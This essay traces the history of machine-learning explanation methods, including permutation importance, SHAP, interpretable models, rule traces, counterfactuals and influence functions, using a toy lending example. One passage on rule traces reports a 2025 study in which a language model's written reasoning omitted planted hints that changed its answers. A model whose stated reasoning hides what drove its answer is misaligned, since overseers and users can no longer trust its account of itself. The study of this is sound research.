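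Hancox-Li and Kumar also suggest that Breiman only simulated removing features because he never intended to remove any. But in the paper that introduced the measure, he trained new forests on just one or two features to check what the scores meant. A simpler explanation is that shuffling let him score every feature without retraining.

Breiman's values also can't explain much about SHAP, which came mainly from LIME and game theory. SHAP never compares a prediction with what happened, so a borrower's attributions are the same whether or not the borrower repays. The idea of measuring importance by lost accuracy shaped permutation importance and the methods derived from it.

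### What the critics offered instead

Neither Efron nor Hoadley proposed a rival importance measure. Efron's nearest equivalent was a count of how often a selection procedure kept each feature, which would also have given one number per feature.

His larger complaint was about the purpose of statistics. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog on causal inference, quotes him and David Cox together on this point. Cox wrote that the broader objective was to find descriptions of data that are "potentially causal". If the field had followed them, it might have put more effort into experiments and causal diagrams, but their comments contain no procedure for explaining a random forest.

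Hoadley doubted that importance could be measured at all, but he liked Breiman's measure and suggested a use for it. His company, Fair Isaac, later used a similar one. Fahner's (2013) slides for the company, *Imposing Domain Knowledge on Algorithmic Learning*, list importance scores from boosted trees among "eminently useful model diagnostics". The most important variable, the borrower's debt relative to income, scores 1.00, while the number of delinquencies scores 0.49 and the reason for the loan 0.07. This makes it hard to present Fair Isaac as the source of a rejected alternative to importance scores, though the slides don't show that Hoadley would have agreed with every use of them.

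Hoadley offered a different kind of model, which people could understand without a separate explanation. Breiman dismissed the success of Hoadley's company with such models as an exception. Their exchange is better evidence that the field passed over an alternative than anything the critics wrote about measuring importance.

### Whether Breiman's standing decided the matter

Some statisticians disagreed with Breiman. Kass writes that he rejected Breiman's analysis in 2001, was reassured to find that Cox and Efron had reacted similarly, and still thought much the same twenty years later. Jones calls Breiman a "renegade statistician". Breiman had more influence on machine learning than on statistics, but his reputation is difficult to separate from the usefulness of his algorithms.

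Jones also shows that similar attitudes arose elsewhere. In 1962 the American mathematician John Tukey called for data analysis that would seek "scope and usefulness rather than security". In France, Jean-Paul Benzécri built a school of computer-based descriptive statistics in tension with mathematical statistics. In Japan, Hayashi Chikiō promoted a "science of data" and dismissed mathematical statistics as "good-for-nothing". Vapnik and other Soviet researchers had come to similar views. Not all of these people cared mainly about prediction, but they all concluded, independently of Breiman, that academic statistics was too far removed from data.

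Even shuffling probably didn't depend on him, since engineers use a close relative of it to estimate Sobol's total index.

This evidence weakens the case for Breiman's personal importance more than the case for social causes. American and Soviet researchers both had military or state support, computers and large amounts of data. With other funding, both countries might have produced different methods. Kinzel points out that a result can be inevitable under certain conditions and still be contingent on those conditions. The preference for prediction may be an example, since it seems to have depended on Cold War institutions but not on any one person.

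### Cost and generality

Hancox-Li and Kumar also quote a different explanation for why shuffling has survived, from its critics Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch. Shuffling takes little computation, works with any model, has no settings to tune, gives statistically stable results, and is easy to explain to users in applied fields.

A method that retrains on every subset of 30 features must train more than a billion new models. Janssen and colleagues attribute scientists' limited acceptance of such methods to the large amount of computation they require. They don't test this explanation, but it fits the history of order-averaging, which stayed obscure while it was slow and spread after fast programs appeared.

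Preferring general methods that need little computation is also a value judgment, as Hancox-Li and Kumar could answer, but almost everyone with limited computer time shares it, including people who reject Breiman's view of science. The preference therefore doesn't show that his values in particular decided the outcome.

### Values in axioms, packages and benchmarks

Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that the usual ways of justifying, distributing and testing attribution methods also favour some purposes over others, while appearing neutral. This part of their argument doesn't depend on Breiman.

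They start with axioms. Researchers often call a property "desirable" without specifying who wants it or for what. Additivity, for example, seems natural because it holds in linear regression, where a feature's attribution is

coefficient × (feature's value − feature's average)

In that setting, the same number is also the amount the prediction would change if the feature returned to its average. For a model with interactions, such as the toy lender's, the attribution differs from that change, so a user who brings expectations from regression will misread the attribution.

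Their second criticism is about portability. An analyst can attach a package to almost any model and get a polished chart without knowing how it works or who will use the result. Hancox-Li and Kumar suggest that designers should make some explanations less smooth. A chart could mark the attributions of strongly correlated features as uncertain, or show several methods' results together so that users can see where they differ.

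They also warn against universal benchmarks, because researchers may optimise the score instead of helping users. The toy lender supports this worry. One benchmark they discuss, "faithfulness", removes different sets of features and measures how closely the drops in the output correlate with the summed attributions of the removed features. For the applicant with a job and a home, the drops are 0 with nothing removed, 40 without the job, 50 without the home, and 60 without both.

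| Attributions (job, home) | What they describe | Correlation with the drops |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 35 | A division of the 60 points | 0.944 |
| 40, 50 | What losing each one would cost | 0.943 |

The benchmark barely separates the two, although they answer different questions. An analyst can't use it to decide which one the applicant needs.

The best reply is that some standards apply whatever the audience. If a heat map stays the same when someone replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, it can't show anyone, whether doctor or engineer, what the network learned. Axioms can also help people disagree productively, because a stated assumption is easier to challenge than a hidden one. Janssen and colleagues write their axioms for a stated purpose, learning about data, and say they don't claim a unique solution.

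Portability has a similar defence. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted the same display for every classifier so that a hospital could change its model without retraining its staff. This meets a practical need of users, so it doesn't show that the designers ignored them. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that popular methods and formal reasoning can be useful. Their argument is strongest against the claim that a method is right for every purpose because it satisfies certain axioms or does well on a benchmark.

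### One average, several discoveries

The strongest evidence that the methods were inevitable is that people in game theory, statistics and machine learning all arrived at averaging over the orders in which players or variables can be added. The historian Gregory Radick proposes that such convergence makes a result look more inevitable if the researchers worked independently and really found the same thing.

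Both conditions are hard to meet. Radick's example is the rediscovery of Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900 by the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak. All three had known of Mendel's work earlier in their research, and the principles they announced only partly matched his conclusions.

The evidence for independent discovery is somewhat stronger for order-averaging. The 1980 regression textbook doesn't mention Shapley, so its version seems to be a separate discovery. Several later appearances are weaker evidence, because Kruskal popularized the textbook's idea, while Lipovetsky and Conklin, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and Datta and colleagues took Shapley's rule from game theory and found new uses for it. The long list of names therefore includes at least two independent discoveries, but far fewer than it seems to.

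The results also divided different quantities, including a coalition's earnings, explained variation, and a single prediction. The shares in Kruskal's main version didn't sum to the total.

Most of these researchers already wanted additive shares. If someone also wants to treat features alike and has no natural order for them, averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders is an obvious solution, and under Shapley's full set of axioms it is the only one. Calling the result inevitable on those terms does little more than restate the assumptions.

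Not everyone who wanted additive shares arrived at Shapley's rule. Hoffman's relative weights sum to 1, and Feldman's method divides R² by giving unequal weights to the orders in which variables enter the regression. Others did without additivity. Harp listed "joint effects" separately, and Breiman's scores don't sum to the model's error or any other fixed total.

A more recent measure, marginal contribution feature importance, also drops additivity. Amnon Catav and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for scientists who want to explain data:

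importance of feature j = largest gain in predictive power from adding j to any subset of the other features

When the lender's two features always agree, Shapley's rule gives each of them 450, half of the total variance of 900, and retraining without one feature gives each 0. The new measure gives each the full 900, because either feature alone explains all the variance. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease might prefer the new measure, since a duplicate measurement doesn't make a gene less relevant.

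The measure requires a model for every subset of features, which is impractical for more than a few features. Janssen and colleagues developed a related measure that first removes from the other features whatever they share with the feature of interest, and then needs only two models per feature, or 60 for a dataset with 30 features.

The demand for additive shares may have a common origin in models such as credit scorecards, linear regression and naive Bayes, which add up contributions from separate features, partly because this made them easy to compute and understand. People who had learned from these models would naturally want a neural network's predictions broken down in the same way. That could explain why the demand kept returning, but it doesn't show that every tradition of explanation would have produced it.

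### What a refused applicant could have learned

Several other forms of explanation have existed for decades. Suppose the lender approves anyone with at least 50 points, and an applicant with a job but no home scores 10. Each form would give this applicant different information about the refusal.

| Form of explanation | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Attribution from the mean score | Job +8.75, no home −21.25 |
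| Rule trace | The program applied the rule "no home, so refuse" |
| Tree extracted from the model | Only people with both a home and a job are approved |
| Additive model used in place of the original | The job earned 25 points and a home would have earned 35 |
| Counterfactual | Owning a home would have led to approval |
| Influential examples | Which past applicants' records most affected the score |

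The alternatives look easier in the table than they are, because the lender's model uses only two features. With 200 features, the tree might be too large to read, and the counterfactual might be one of thousands. Even so, people have built and used these alternatives, so they meet the demand to "put up" better than an imaginary physics without quarks would.

### Rule traces and extracted trees

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if–then rules supplied by specialists. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, or why it had requested a piece of information, in which case it would display the rule it was checking. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) cite MYCIN as evidence that the demand for explanation is much older than the label "explainable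 AI".

A rule trace shows which steps a program took. Its supporters came from expert systems, a field that Jones says had higher status than pattern recognition until recently. The method declined when developers turned to models that learn from data, since a forest or a neural network has no written rules to display. This could have happened even if doctors had found traces helpful.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text resembles the traces that older programs such as MYCIN produced. But the text may leave out what determined the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints into questions and looked for cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. MYCIN's traces were more reliable in this respect because they displayed the rules the program had used.

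Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, tried to recover readable rules from neural networks. Their program TREPAN, published in 1996, grows a decision tree that imitates a trained network:

1. Ask the network to classify the training cases.
2. Choose a question that separates the cases according to the network's answers.
3. If a branch has too few cases, invent more that fit it and ask the network to classify those too.
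4. Continue with the branch where another question would most improve the match with the network.

The tree describes how the network behaves across all cases. Its quality depends on its fidelity, the proportion of cases on which it agrees with the network. If fidelity is 90%, then in one case out of ten the tree explains a decision the network didn't make.

Breiman worked on the same problem in *Born Again Trees*, a 1996 report with Nong Shang about replacing a combination of many predictors with a single tree that represents it. He was therefore also looking for a readable substitute, even though his values supposedly steered the field towards importance scores. Extracted trees remain available as surrogate models, but feature importance and SHAP were more common in the British survey of 2024. LIME also imitates the model, but with a short list of weights for one case instead of a tree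 for the whole model.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the need to imitate a complex model. She has argued since at least 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly. These include small decision trees and additive models, in which the prediction is a sum of separate curves:

f(x) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

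Each curve can bend, so a model of reoffending could represent a risk that falls steeply with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't do.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses Breiman's own Rashomon effect to challenge his belief that accurate models generally had to be complex. She argues that if many different models are about equally good, some are likely to be simple. Noise in the outcomes makes this more likely, because it leaves less real structure for complex models to capture.

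She learned this from a project in New York that began in 2007. Her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' notes and records of electrical cables, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because power engineers could understand the simple models, they could point out mistakes in the data, and this improved the predictions.

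Rudin attributes Breiman's mistake to both the research culture and the limits of computers at the time. Data modellers used overly simple equations, algorithmic modellers didn't care about simplicity, and few people looked for anything in between. The CART program chose one split at a time, so it could miss a better tree. Rudin thinks computers in 1984 could do little else, whereas newer programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes.

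Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems, such as predicting loan default or disease. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so the answer has little noise, and she accepts that complex networks are better for images and language. Breiman's results fit this distinction, since forests improved on single trees far more for recognizing letters than for predicting diabetes. But he compared forests with CART trees, so the results can't show how well the best possible small tree would have done.

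The theory also implies that simple models probably exist but doesn't guarantee it, and someone still has to find them. The toy lender's best additive approximation, 25a + 35b − 7.5, explains 89% of the variance in the scores but leaves out the bonus for having both a job and a home. A tree with four branches would reproduce every score. Mattioli and colleagues add that a complete explanation of even an accurate, interpretable model would usually be too much for a person to understand.

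If several simple models are equally good, the reasons for refusing the same loan may depend on which one the lender uses. The lender can explain its decision correctly, but the applicant could reasonably ask why it didn't use another model. For questions about the world, Rudin prefers to study the importance of variables across many good models.

Rudin's proposal is the best evidence that attribution of complex models did not have to develop. Fair Isaac had accurate, readable models before SHAP existed, and Rudin reports that more recent experiments on the company's data again found no loss of accuracy from using such models. But her alternative changes the model more than the form of explanation. An additive model still gives each feature a number for each applicant, and these numbers sum to the score. If all lenders had followed Hoadley, they would have had less use for SHAP, but they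 would probably still be providing feature attributions.

### Changes that would reverse a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to search for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − desired score)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term keeps the new score close to the desired one and the second keeps the altered case close to the real one. The program increases λ until the new score is close enough. The researchers wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change, without needing to see inside the model.

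David Martens and Foster Provost published a related method for text classifiers in 2014, before LIME and SHAP. It looks for a small set of words whose removal would change a document's class. Counterfactuals were therefore available when attribution was becoming standard. They may have spread less because engineers, the main users in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, wanted an overview of what a model was doing, whereas a refused applicant would want to know what could change the decision.

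*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, which Martens and Provost also helped write, gives an example in favour of counterfactuals. A bank could send a rejected applicant a SHAP list of 100 features, when a counterfactual would show that another $200 of income would have been enough for approval. The paper also describes problems with counterfactuals. An explanation may reveal the bank's secret income threshold. A bank could also tell a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, without revealing that the model would have approved a man with the same file.

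A programmer has to define distance, and that choice affects the advice. If the lender required only 10 points, an applicant with neither a job nor a home could qualify by getting either one. If distance is the number of features changed, the two options are equally close, although finding a job is usually easier than buying a house. Hancox-Li and Kumar make the related point about attribution that most applicants can't change one feature without changing others.

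Counterfactuals had a strong position in research and law by 2025. Martens and colleagues list them among the popular approaches, alongside feature importance and heat maps, and the European Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual explanation might satisfy the GDPR. They have not replaced attribution and don't need to, because the two serve different purposes. For example, an engineer checking whether a model relies too much on postcodes would learn little from knowing that one applicant was $200 short of approval.

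### Influential training examples

Another option is data attribution, which explains a prediction in terms of the past cases that shaped it. Suppose a lender predicts a new borrower's loss by averaging the losses on 20 similar loans. The losses total $200, so the prediction is $10. One of the loans lost $48. Without it, the average would be ($200 − $48)/19 = $8, so that loan raised the prediction by $2.

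Retraining a large model once for each example left out would take too long. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, at Stanford, adapted influence functions, a shortcut from statistics. The method uses slopes to estimate how the model's parameters, and then its prediction, would shift if one training example counted slightly less. The estimate can be poor for deep networks, because a small change in the training data may lead to a different solution.

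Influential examples mainly help people who can change the training data. A developer could use them to find a mislabelled photograph or the source of a false statement by a language model. A refused loan applicant would get less from them, because the lender could hardly share other customers' files and the applicant couldn't change those customers' past loans.
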